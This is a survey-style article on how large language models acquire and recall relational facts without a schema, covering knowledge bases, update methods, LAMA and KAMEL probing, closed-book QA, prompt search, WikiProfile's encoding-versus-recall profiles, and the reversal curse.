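# Relational world knowledge in large language models: what they learn without a schema, and how that knowledge is added, edited and retrieved

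## What are relational knowledge and a schema, and where can a language model's knowledge be kept?

Relational world knowledge is knowledge of how things are related, such as where a person was born, who employs her, or which country a city belongs to. For decades computer scientists have kept such facts in databases built for the purpose. Large language models, which are neural networks that learn to continue text, also learn many of these facts from ordinary prose, without being given a list of the kinds of fact to look for. The terms used to discuss how much they learn, in what form, and how to correct it later come from two fields, databases and neural networks.

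### Triples, knowledge bases and schemas

The usual unit is the triple, a fact written as subject, relation and object. Two triples about the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, as things stood in 2020, are:

- (Cristiano Ronaldo, born in, Funchal)
- (Cristiano Ronaldo, employed by, Juventus)

Safavi and Koutra (2021), in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, define a knowledge base as a set of entities E, a set of relation types R, and triples (s, r, o) drawn from E × R × E. For example, Ronaldo, Funchal and Juventus are entities, and "born in" and "employed by" are relations. The best-known public knowledge base is Wikidata, which volunteers edit as they do Wikipedia.

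Different entities can share a name. "Ronaldo" is also the Brazilian striker who won the World Cup in 2002, so a knowledge base gives each man his own identifier and attaches the names as labels. *Machine Knowledge* (Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues, 2020) defines an identifier as a string that uniquely denotes one entity. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a tourist board merging its data on Chile with someone else's on Cuba. If both use the bare name "Santiago", the merged data show one city in two countries. Some knowledge bases also add dates, so that the Juventus triple holds only from 2018 to 2021.

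A schema specifies in advance which entity types and relations a knowledge base permits and how they may combine. It might require "born in" to have a person as subject and a place as object. Hogan and colleagues distinguish two uses of such a rule. A semantic schema lets a program infer new facts, such as that Funchal is a place, which follows from the first triple even if nobody entered it. A validating schema lets a program check existing facts and report an entry that lacks a required date or has an object of the wrong type. Weikum and colleagues give the example of a music database with a new record awarding a Grammy to Jeff Bezos. His types (businessperson, billionaire, company founder) have nothing to do with music, so a program applying the rule that a Grammy winner must be a musician flags the record as a likely error.

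A schema provides consistency and allows exact queries. A request for every player born in Funchal whom an Italian club employed in 2020 returns all the matching entries, and the same ones each time. The list may still be incomplete, because large knowledge bases generally work under what Hogan and colleagues call the open-world assumption, which means that a missing triple may be a true fact that nobody has entered.

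People have to design a schema, fill it and keep revising it, and Safavi and Koutra note that hand-built knowledge bases are often highly incomplete as a result. A schema can also leave out relations that its designers didn't foresee. Weikum and colleagues give the example of asking who filled in for Bob Dylan at the Nobel ceremony in Stockholm. The answer is Patti Smith, but a designer would be unlikely to list "filled in for" as a relation, and Weikum and colleagues expect a system to need text as well as a knowledge base to find the answer. They also point out that the big knowledge bases have already given up on a rigid schema. Their types and relations can number in the tens or hundreds of thousands, too many to manage as strictly as a database schema, so maintainers add new ones as they go. The contrast between a knowledge base with a schema and a language model without one is therefore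 real, but partly a matter of degree.

Open information extraction was the earlier attempt to do without a predefined list of relations. Banko and colleagues proposed it in 2007 with a program called TextRunner, which, according to *Open Information Extraction* (2016), aims to extract every relation it can. *Relation Extraction* (2017), a survey, explains that heuristic rules first labelled a set of candidate triples as good or bad. The program learned from those labels, ran over the whole corpus, and then merged triples whose entities and relation were identical. The relation in such a triple is a string of words from the sentence, which made some of the output useless. For example, from a sentence in which John made a promise to Alice, a program could keep "made" as the relation and leave out the promise. A successor, ReVerb, reduced the problem by finding the whole relation phrase before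 the entities.

A harder problem is that, without a schema, "plays for", "signed with" and "turned out for" are stored as different relations, so people who use the results have to work out that all three relate to who employs Ronaldo. *Multilingual Relation Extraction using Compositional Universal Schema* (2015) describes the approach's coverage as impressive but its output as hard to use in any task that expects a fixed schema.

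### How a language model comes to hold facts

A language model does no extraction at all. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token given those before it, p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. If the training text contains many sentences to the effect that Ronaldo was born in Funchal, weights that favour "Funchal" after "Ronaldo was born in" reduce the error. In this way the fact gets in, though nobody ever wrote the triple. (Some older models, such as Google's BERT, learn to fill a blank inside a sentence instead of continuing it. The logic is the same.)

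Almost all these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention lets a token's vector take in information from the vectors of other tokens. The MLP layer, also called the feed-forward layer, then processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their result to what was there before, so that, leaving out some rescaling, the vector for token i after layer ℓ is

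hᵢ(ℓ) = hᵢ(ℓ−1) + aᵢ(ℓ) + mᵢ(ℓ),

where a is the output of attention and m that of the MLP layer. The vector h is the token's hidden state. From the final hidden state of the last token the model computes its probabilities for the next one. Many researchers suspect that the MLP layers do much of the storing of facts: they are "widely hypothesized" to work as key-value memories, in the words of *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026).

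The difference between weights and hidden states matters for any update to a model's knowledge. Weights stay fixed after training, while the model computes new hidden states for every input. Telling the model in a prompt that Ronaldo has changed clubs changes the hidden states for that conversation but not the weights.

A model therefore has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of T5, a Google model that cannot name the winner of the 2020 US election because its training text came from a web crawl of April 2019. Of Ronaldo's two triples, the one giving his birthplace will not change, but the one giving his employer did in 2021, when he moved from Juventus to Manchester United. Jang and colleagues kept "was born in" and excluded "works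 for" when they listed relations that do not change over time. They also found that mixing newer text into a much larger, older corpus before training does not guarantee that the model ends up with the recent answer.

### Sorting models by what supervised them

Safavi and Koutra arrange models by how much of a knowledge base they are trained on. Models at the word level are trained on none of it. They learn to predict tokens in text, so any relational knowledge they acquire comes from assertions the text happens to contain.

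Entity-level training teaches the model what the entities are. A mild version hides a full name, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo", in a sentence and trains the model to restore it. Stronger versions train the model to link the name to the right entry in a knowledge base, or give each entity its own token in the vocabulary. Giving each entity its own token takes a lot of computing resources, since English Wikipedia has about six million entities and BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens. Relation-level training goes further and trains the model on the knowledge base's triples themselves, for instance after turning them into sentences.

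We can properly ask what a model learns without a schema only at the word level, because entity-level training already supplies a list of what exists. Safavi and Koutra found that researchers broadly disagreed about how good word-level knowledge was. They attributed part of the disagreement to the tests, because each study set its own standard for what a model should "know" and so reached its own conclusion.

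### Sorting methods by where an update goes

A second classification covers how a model's knowledge is kept up to date. Jang and colleagues separated explicit methods, which retrieve knowledge from an outside source that people can replace or edit, from implicit methods, which store it in the model's parameters. *How Do Large Language Models Capture the Ever-changing World Knowledge?* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) expanded this distinction into a taxonomy with five families.

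| Family | Side | What changes | Training needed? | Works without access to the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge editing | Implicit | A few chosen weights, or a small added module | For some methods | No |
| Continual learning | Implicit | Many weights, or added layers | Yes | No |
| Memory | Explicit | A store of texts, facts or corrections beside the model | Usually not; some train a helper model | Usually |
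| Document retrieval | Explicit | The document collection | Not with a ready-made retriever | Yes |
| Internet access | Explicit | Nothing in the model; the web itself changes | No | Yes |

In practice, the choice often depends on the last column, because a customer who reaches a commercial model only through its public interface cannot edit it. Where both routes are open, Zhang and colleagues see a trade-off. Changing the weights risks side effects that are hard to estimate, while looking facts up requires extra computation for every answer and leaves the outdated fact in the model, where it can conflict with the new one. Jang and colleagues, who worked on implicit methods, emphasized this last problem, noting that models given the updated text sometimes still produced a false answer.

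*Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests, as a rule of thumb, using an external source for knowledge that changes fast or needs a traceable origin, editing for small, unambiguous corrections, and further training for broad, fairly stable material. By this rule, a transfer rumour about Ronaldo belongs in retrieval, a wrong birthplace should be edited, and general knowledge of football should come from training. The advice is sensible, but in 2023 Zhang and colleagues knew of no experiment that compared these families of methods quantitatively, and they based their own conclusions on comparing separate studies.

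The border between the two sides is also less clean than the table suggests. Trainable memory layers are the plainest case. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, replace the MLP part of a few transformer layers with a large table of keys and values. For each token the layer compares a query vector q with the keys, picks the set I of the few best matches, and returns a weighted sum of their values:

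s = softmax(K_I q), y = s V_I.

Looking up a value in this table resembles retrieval from a store. But training sets every key and value, and the table is part of the model's weights, so the knowledge in it counts as implicit. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) stores later updates in such a table, which makes the table more like an external memory.

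External storage can also depend on how the model is trained. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) keeps facts in a database that people can read and edit, but the model must be pre-trained with that database. The looked-up values are left out of the error that training reduces, so training does little to store them in the weights. Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy classes as implicit an editing method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and retrieves stored corrections from a codebook. They acknowledge that some methods are hybrids and say they sorted them by main mechanism.

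Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models*, put much of this middle ground in its own category, which they define as memory made of parameters that a separate process produces and that plugs into the model when it runs. For anyone maintaining a system, the label probably matters less than whether a person can read and delete an entry, and whether the memory will still work after the model is replaced. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) points out that knowledge in parameter form is tied to one model, so it has to be produced again from readable records for each new generation. Key-value memories keep their entries separate and replaceable, but the entries are vectors that people can't read.

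### Stored, produced, organised

The claim that a language model "knows" where Ronaldo was born can mean that the model stores the fact, that it can produce the fact, or that the fact is organized with other facts as it would be in a knowledge base. Studies often don't distinguish these meanings, and evidence for one is weak evidence for another.

A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. It may complete a passage from Ronaldo's biography with "Funchal" but fail when someone asks which five-time winner of the Ballon d'Or comes from Funchal. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines a fact as encoded if the model gets it right more than half the time on at least one task that closely resembles the original text. It defines a fact as known only if the model passes every one of several questions, in different wordings and from both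 ends of the relation. A model can also give a right answer without having stored the fact. If it has read nothing about a man called João Ferreira, it may still guess from his name that he was born in Portugal, and will often be right.

A knowledge base also organises its facts. It stores everything about Cristiano Ronaldo under one identifier, whether the source called him Cristiano or CR7, and everything about the Brazilian Ronaldo under another. A rule can ensure that each has only one recorded birthplace, and anyone can print or count the full list of triples. A language model might answer every question about Ronaldo correctly and still lack this organisation, because it has no list to print and no rule that makes its answers about "Cristiano" agree with its answers about "CR7".

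Many benchmarks take their questions from the triples of an existing knowledge base, so they can test only relations that a schema already contains. Calderon and colleagues instead drew their questions from Wikipedia's prose. They treat each fact as a proposition about two entities, because the link between them is often too complex for a single named relation. A model's score on a triple-based benchmark therefore doesn't show how much it knows about relations outside the schema, such as "filled in for Bob Dylan".

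## What did the first tests of language models as knowledge bases show?

From 2019 to about 2023, researchers tested whether a language model could replace a knowledge base. The model they studied most, BERT-large, has 340 million parameters, which is small by today's standards, so its scores are not a good guide to current models. The tests and the objections to them still matter because later work builds on both.

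### The LAMA probe

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, started the debate with a benchmark called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis). By their definition, a model knows a fact if it can fill in the missing object in a sentence that expresses the fact. The test works like this:

1. Take a triple from an existing collection, such as (Dante, born in, Florence).
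2. Put the subject into a sentence template that the researchers wrote by hand for that relation, here "X was born in Y".
3. Leave the object blank: "Dante was born in ___".
4. Have the model rank about 21,000 candidate words by how probable they are in the blank.
5. Score 1 if the correct word comes first, and 0 otherwise.

The average of these scores is called precision at 1. Petroni and colleagues averaged within each relation and then across relations. When several objects were correct, they removed the others from the ranking so that a model wasn't penalized for ranking another correct answer higher. Every answer had to be a single token, which allowed "Florence" but not "New York", because longer answers require extra settings that would make the measurement less clear.

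Most of LAMA's facts came from T-REx, a collection that pairs Wikidata triples with Wikipedia text, which supplied 34,039 facts in 41 relations. LAMA also had 5,527 facts about births and deaths from a Google collection, 11,458 commonsense facts from the knowledge base ConceptNet, and 305 questions from the reading test SQuAD, which the researchers reworded as fill-in-the-blank sentences.

On the T-REx part, BERT-large ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%. The researchers also ran a relation extractor, a program trained to pull triples out of sentences, on the sentences that stated the facts. It scored 6.1% when it had to match entity names by itself. With an "oracle" for entity linking it scored 33.8%, but this was generous because the program got credit whenever it found a relation of the right type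 in the sentence, even with the wrong subject or object. BERT did about as well without seeing the sentences or being trained for the task.

The results behind the average varied widely by type of relation. On one-to-one relations, BERT-large scored 74.5% and the extractor 10.0%, but this group has only two relations, "capital" and "capital of". On many-to-one relations such as birthplace, where many people share a city but each has only one, both scored about 34%. On many-to-many relations such as "shares border with", BERT-large scored 24.3% and the extractor 36.7%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 22.0% there, only 2.3 points below BERT-large.

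Petroni and colleagues regarded all these scores as a lower bound, since a different template might retrieve facts that theirs had missed. The right word was among BERT's top ten predictions in about 60% of cases. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT-large gave Rome and Florence almost the same probability, but it was marked wrong because it ranked Rome above Florence, the correct answer. Petroni and colleagues also warned that BERT might have learned only which words tend to occur together.

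### Closed-book questions

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, tried ordinary questions instead of blanks. They took T5, which turns one text into another, and trained it further on question-and-answer pairs with no supporting documents. T5 then had to answer new questions from its weights alone, like a student in a closed-book exam. Natural Questions and WebQuestions consist of questions that people typed into a search engine, and TriviaQA comes from quiz websites. The scores are percentages of answers that matched the expected one exactly:

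| Model | Parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA (test set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220 million | 25.9 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 43.4 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 50.1 |
| T5-11B with name-and-date training | 11 billion | 34.8 | 40.8 | 60.5 |

Larger models did better on every dataset. The last row includes an extra training stage in which T5 practised restoring names and dates hidden in Wikipedia sentences. With the same extra stage, a variant of T5-11B scored 42.8 on WebQuestions, slightly above the 42.4 scored by the best system that looked up documents. On Natural Questions it trailed, with 35.2 against 41.5. Safavi and Koutra classify the extra stage as entity-level training, so the fourth row is the fairer measure of what the model had learned from plain text.

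Exact matching also undercounted correct answers. Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 Natural Questions answers that the program had marked wrong, and found that only 62% were wrong. For example, T5 named a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center when asked where the US launches space shuttles from, but the only accepted answer was "florida". Correcting for such cases, and leaving out questions nobody could answer without knowing the date or article they referred to, brought the score to 57.8. Systems that look up documents would also gain from this correction, though probably less.

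Roberts and colleagues acknowledged that T5 gave no source for its answers, made up plausible answers when it was unsure, and offered no way to update or remove a particular fact. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that BART, a similar model, had trouble both retaining details and answering questions about what it had retained. Safavi and Koutra report that T5's accuracy fell considerably on facts it had not seen in training, while the accuracy of systems with access to documents fell less.

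### Guessing from names and frequencies

BERT correctly predicts that the native language of the French actor Jean Marais is French, but it predicts Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, used this pair to argue that BERT's answers are often guesses based on the name. To measure the effect, they removed from LAMA any question whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. They also asked BERT which language, city or country a person's first name or surname is common in, and removed the original question if the right answer was among the top three replies. On the remaining questions, accuracy fell from 29.2% to 20.2% for BERT-base, the smaller version, and from 30.6% to 23.0% for BERT-large.

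About a third of BERT-base's score therefore depended on questions with names that hinted at the answer. The filter may be too strict, since BERT could both associate "Jean" with French and know about Marais, and we can't tell from his case which produced the answer. To reduce the reliance on names, Poerner and colleagues replaced the name in the question with a vector for the entity, learned from Wikipedia's text and links. Removing the easy questions then lowered the score only slightly, from 29.1% to 28.2%. However, this method needs a list of entities, so it gives up part of what made a language model attractive.

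Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, suspected a cruder shortcut, that BERT was guessing typical answers for each relation. In LAMA, the five most common answers to a relation cover 48% of its questions on average. They built a second dataset, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations but with every answer equally frequent. BERT-large's precision fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI. Its five most frequent predictions for each relation still made up 52% of its predictions, although the five most common correct answers now covered only 8% of the questions. When Cao and colleagues hid the subject as well, so that BERT saw only "___ was born in ___", its predictions still correlated above 0.6 with those it made for full questions in more than half of the relations.

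They concluded that BERT was mostly guessing, biased by the prompt, and that earlier scores were unreliable measures of knowledge. The evidence for a strong bias is good, but their results also suggest that BERT was using other information. Always giving the most common answer would score 22.0% on LAMA and only 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, so BERT beat that strategy by about 8 points on LAMA and 15 on WIKI-UNI. Some of those 15 points may come from names that hint at the answer, which WIKI-UNI did not remove. BERT's precision may also have fallen partly because WIKI-UNI, with its evenly distributed answers, has more questions about obscure places.

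### Better prompts, or prompts that learn the answers?

Better prompts raised LAMA's scores, as expected if those scores were a lower bound. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, collected alternative wordings of the prompts from text and by paraphrasing. The best single prompts raised BERT-base's score from 31.1% to 34.1%, and combining the answers to several prompts raised it to 39.6%.

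Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, let a program write the prompt. It starts with a few placeholder tokens between the subject and the blank and replaces them one at a time. For every word in the vocabulary it estimates how much a swap would help, with the score

wᵀ ∇ log p(y | prompt),

where w is the candidate word's vector, y is the right answer, and the gradient gives the direction in which a change to the placeholder's vector would make y more probable. The program then tries the most promising words on training triples, none of which are in LAMA, and keeps the best. This reached 43.3%, with prompts that no person would write. The one for citizenship includes the words "badminton pieces internationally representing".

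Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of words. Their method, OptiPrompt, directly adjusts a few vectors next to the subject to minimise the average of −log P(o | s, prompt) over training pairs of subject s and object o. It scored 48.6%. They then asked whether this score showed that BERT held more facts or that the prompts had learned the answers from the training triples.

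To find out, they reset all of BERT's weights to random numbers, which wiped out anything it had learned from text. OptiPrompt still got some facts right. Even without a language model, a simple classifier that looked only at the words in the subject's name scored 24.6%, for instance by learning that anything with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA. One AutoPrompt prompt for the position a person held produced "bishop" for every person in the test. Zhong and colleagues then called a fact easy if this classifier, or a partly or fully randomised BERT trained on the same triples, could predict it, and hard if none of them could:

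| Prompts for BERT-base | Hard | Easy | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA's handwritten prompts | 24.3% | 41.5% | 31.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues' prompts | 25.6% | 47.0% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 26.7% | 68.2% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 33.0% | 75.6% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt gained almost 27 points on easy facts and only 2.4 on hard ones, so most of its improvement probably came from learning which answers were likely. OptiPrompt gained 8.7 points on the hard facts, which is decent evidence that the handwritten prompts had missed some knowledge, though Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that some hard facts may also follow from patterns their controls did not catch.

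Cao and colleagues were more critical of prompt search. For where someone worked, the automatically collected prompt "X was born in ___" scored 40.3%, against 11.0% for "X used to work in ___", simply because its usual answers fitted the dataset better. But some of LAMA's handwritten prompts were also poor. Its citizenship prompt was "X is ___ citizen", which in English needs a word like "Norwegian", but the expected answer was "Norway". BERT-large scored zero on this prompt, which is little evidence that the model lacked the information.

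*How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reported large gains from a simpler aid, which was to put a few example facts of the same relation before the question. Cao and colleagues found that such examples mainly helped BERT give the right type of answer, such as a city, and did not help it choose the right city.

### Negation and distraction

Unlike a knowledge base, a language model has no safeguard against producing both a statement and its negation. When Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted "not" into LAMA's sentences in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". On many-to-one relations, its top prediction was the same with and without the negation 45% of the time.

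They also put a misleading word in front of questions that BERT-large had answered correctly. The model gave Moscow as Anatoly Alexine's birthplace, but changed its answer to Kiev when they wrote "Kiev?" before the question. When the misleading words came from BERT's own plausible wrong answers, precision on many-to-one relations fell by 60 points, compared with 22 for random words. It still fell by 41 points when twenty neutral sentences separated the misleading word from the question.

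Kassner and Schütze concluded that BERT matches patterns more than it recalls facts. Their negation test is a somewhat unfair test of stored facts, because a model has to put some word in the blank and "was not born in ___" has thousands of true completions. The distraction test is better evidence about reliability, because BERT had given the correct answers before the distracting words were added, and its errors came from how easily those words displaced them.

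Training could fix part of this problem. Kassner and Schütze trained a new BERT on artificial sentences, half of them negated. It memorised about 90% of the training sentences but got only 20% of the unseen cases right. After further training to label sentences true or false, it labelled all the unseen sentences correctly.

### More relations and longer answers

*KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) widened the test to 234 Wikidata relations and 46,800 questions. Answers could be several tokens long, be numbers, or include up to ten items. The scoring accepted alternative names, so "USA" counted for "United States of America". Kalo and Fichtel showed the model up to ten examples from the same relation before each question. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that the model gives.

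The best model, OPT-13b, scored 52.9% on LAMA and 17.6% on KAMEL. Always choosing the most common answer scored 9.7%. On the 40 relations that the two tests share, OPT-13b scored 24.0% on KAMEL, so most of the drop came from harder questions about those shared relations rather than from the new ones. LAMA's single-token rule favoured countries and big cities, while KAMEL's answers also included villages.

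Some high scores were still poor evidence of knowledge. OPT-13b got 93% on animal breeds because most of the animals were racehorses and nearly all racehorses are Thoroughbreds. It got zero on "shares border with", where most questions concerned small municipalities, and zero on years of birth, which it missed by 59 years on average. Size helped less than it had with T5. GPT-J, with about half as many parameters as OPT-13b, scored 17.3%. All the facts appear in Wikipedia, so the models had probably been trained on them. KAMEL could not show whether the models had failed to store the facts or failed to recall them. Calderon and colleagues later built a benchmark, WikiProfile, to test this distinction.

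### What should count as knowing?

Safavi and Koutra observed that the disagreement over these results was partly about what "knowing" means. The paraphrase study by Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, shows how much the conclusion depends on that definition. They wrote 328 wordings for 38 relations and let BERT-large choose only among the possible answers for each relation. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in ___" with Amsterdam, but chose Madagascar when the wording was "is native to" and Luxembourg when it was "is a ___-born person".

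For relations with one right answer, BERT-large gave the same answer to two wordings 61.1% of the time. Its share of "known" facts depended on the rule:

- 65.7% if at least one wording has to produce the right answer
- 48.1% if LAMA's original wording has to
- 29.5% if every wording has to

The first rule is defensible for a researcher who wants to know whether the training text left any trace of a fact, although it also gives a guesser several tries. Anyone who plans to replace a database with a model needs something close to the last rule. Petroni and colleagues asked whether a model could produce the object at all, and they found the results promising. The same model did poorly when Poerner and colleagues required the answer to depend on the person rather than the name, and when Elazar and colleagues required it to stay the same after the question was reworded.

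Elazar and colleagues also trained BERT-base to give matching answers across different wordings of three relations, and its consistency on 25 other relations rose from 58.2% to 64.0%. They also noted that a knowledge base can return several answers or none, which the probe did not allow.

These tests did not settle whether language models can do without a schema. Petroni and colleagues had listed this among the models' main attractions, saying that they "require no schema engineering" and accept questions about an open class of relations. But nearly all of LAMA's questions used relations already defined by Wikidata, ConceptNet or Google's collection. Petroni and colleagues chose not to blank out the relation itself, partly because a relation can be worded in many ways and they saw no clear way to score the answers. KAMEL covered more relations, but also took them from Wikidata.

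The people who wrote the quiz and search questions put to T5 had no list of relations to follow, so these questions came closer to testing what a model learns without a schema. But Roberts and colleagues did not separate the questions that fit a knowledge base's relations from those that did not. None of these tests had a model generate both the facts and the relations used to express them, as the later GPTKB project did.

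## Do current models fail because facts are missing or because they cannot recall them?

The KAMEL results left open whether models had failed to store facts or failed to recall them. Missing facts call for more training text or a larger model, while stored facts that a model doesn't recall call for better prompts or training that improves recall. Calderon and colleagues try to separate the two with WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten questions about each fact. In early 2026 they tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which were among the strongest then available. Each model answered every question eight times with thinking, which is text a model writes for itself before its final answer, and eight times without.

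### Ten questions about one fact

One of the facts comes from the article on the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of the band Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The band comes first in the text, so it counts as the subject and Paterson as the object. The ten questions are:

- two tests of encoding, which show the model the article's text up to Paterson's name and either let it continue or ask who the bassist was
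- four tests of knowledge without the article, two asking for the bassist (direct) and two asking which band Paterson formed with the others (reverse), in different wordings
- the same four knowledge questions again as multiple choice

If c of the eight answers to question q are correct and i are incorrect, the grade is

g(q) = c / (c + i),

which leaves out the few answers that are too vague to mark. A grade above 0.5 is a pass, so a model encodes the fact if it passes either encoding test and knows it if it passes all four knowledge questions. Models take the encoding tests without thinking, so that they have less chance to work the answer out from other facts. Each fact then gets one of five profiles:

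- **Direct recall:** the model completes the article with Paterson's name and answers all four questions straight away.
- **Recall with thinking:** it completes the article but needs to think before it can answer all four questions.
- **Recall failure:** it completes the article but fails at least one question even with thinking.
- **Encoding failure:** it can neither complete the article nor answer all four questions.
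- **Inference without encoding:** it can't complete the article, but with thinking it answers all four questions, perhaps by working from other things it has stored about Glasgow bands.

The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for six of the models:

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
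| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts. Models trained to think recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but could not recall directly. They recovered less than 20% of the facts they did not encode, which suggests that thinking mostly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

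The share of encoded facts that Gemma models recalled directly rose from 6% in the 1B model to 24% in the 4B model and 47% in the 27B model. However, the larger models also encoded many more facts that they could then fail to recall. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger model stores more but does not necessarily recall better, which is true of the Gemma models only when recall failures are measured as a share of all facts.

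Facts from obscure articles were harder to recall even when a model had encoded them. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of articles and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited fifth and 63.3% of those from the least visited fifth.

### How much of the gap comes from the test?

The definitions make encoding easier to demonstrate than knowledge, because a model needs to pass only one of two encoding tests but all four knowledge questions. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any question, with or without the article, and each result were independent of the others. It would "encode" 99% of the facts and "know" only 66%, close to GPT-5's 95% and 62%. Real results are less independent, since a model that fails on one wording of a question will often fail on the other, but this way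 of counting probably explains some of the gap.

A fairer comparison uses only the direct questions. GPT-5 passed both for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, so it did not reliably recall about 17% of them even when the question followed the article's order. This is good evidence of a recall problem, but the problem is smaller than it appears from the headline figure.

Guessing could also inflate the encoding figures. The article's opening shows that the missing name belongs to a bassist in a Glasgow band formed in 1985, and a capable model might sometimes infer an answer it never stored. Calderon and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to select answers that the preceding text would not give away, but they report no separate control for guessing. The 1B Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts, so the context can't make most answers obvious, though a larger model may use it better. *On the Tip of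 the Tongue* (2026) describes a test with such a control. The test gives the model only the first token of the correct answer, and compares the result with that of giving it the first token of a wrong answer that is of the same type and equally probable beforehand.

*LUMOS* (2026) objects more broadly that studies of this kind rarely check what the model saw in training. Calderon and colleagues could not check this for GPT-5 or Gemini, so they reasonably assumed that Wikipedia was in the training text. They acknowledge that encyclopedic facts are relatively prominent and that the results may not carry over to other sources. The 95–98% figure is therefore an estimate for Wikipedia's opening paragraphs, not for sources such as local newspapers or company records.

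Wording mattered less than it had for BERT. In 104 statistical tests, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in overall success rates between questions that stayed close to the article and more conversational ones. The tests don't show whether each model got the same facts right in both styles.

### The reversal curse

The direction of the question mattered more. GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 82.9% of encoded facts and the reverse questions for 74%. A program can look up a triple in a knowledge base from either end, but a language model may learn a fact in only one direction.

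Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed this with invented celebrities, whom no model could have read about before. They trained GPT-3 further on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 wordings of each fact that all kept the same order. Other facts put the description first, as in a sentence that names the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" as Uriah Hawthorne. They then asked about each fact from both ends:

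| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a model had learned a fact with the name first and was then given the description, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and examples of other facts in both orders did not help. GPT-4 could reverse a fact given in its prompt, so the failure concerns what a model learns in training.

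Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when asked for the child of a parent it had named, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This result is less conclusive than the experiment with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order (child first or parent first) occurred in GPT-4's training text, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid revealing personal information.

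A reverse question also needs a definite answer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two ends of a statement does not always produce a valid inverse. Many people were born in Funchal, so a model asked to name one is not wrong if it doesn't say "Ronaldo". WikiProfile avoids this problem by adding details to its reverse questions. For example, many films may have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the question asks for the one that Paola Cortellesi directed.

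On WikiProfile's four-option multiple-choice questions, however, none of the 13 models did clearly worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, and nine did better. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

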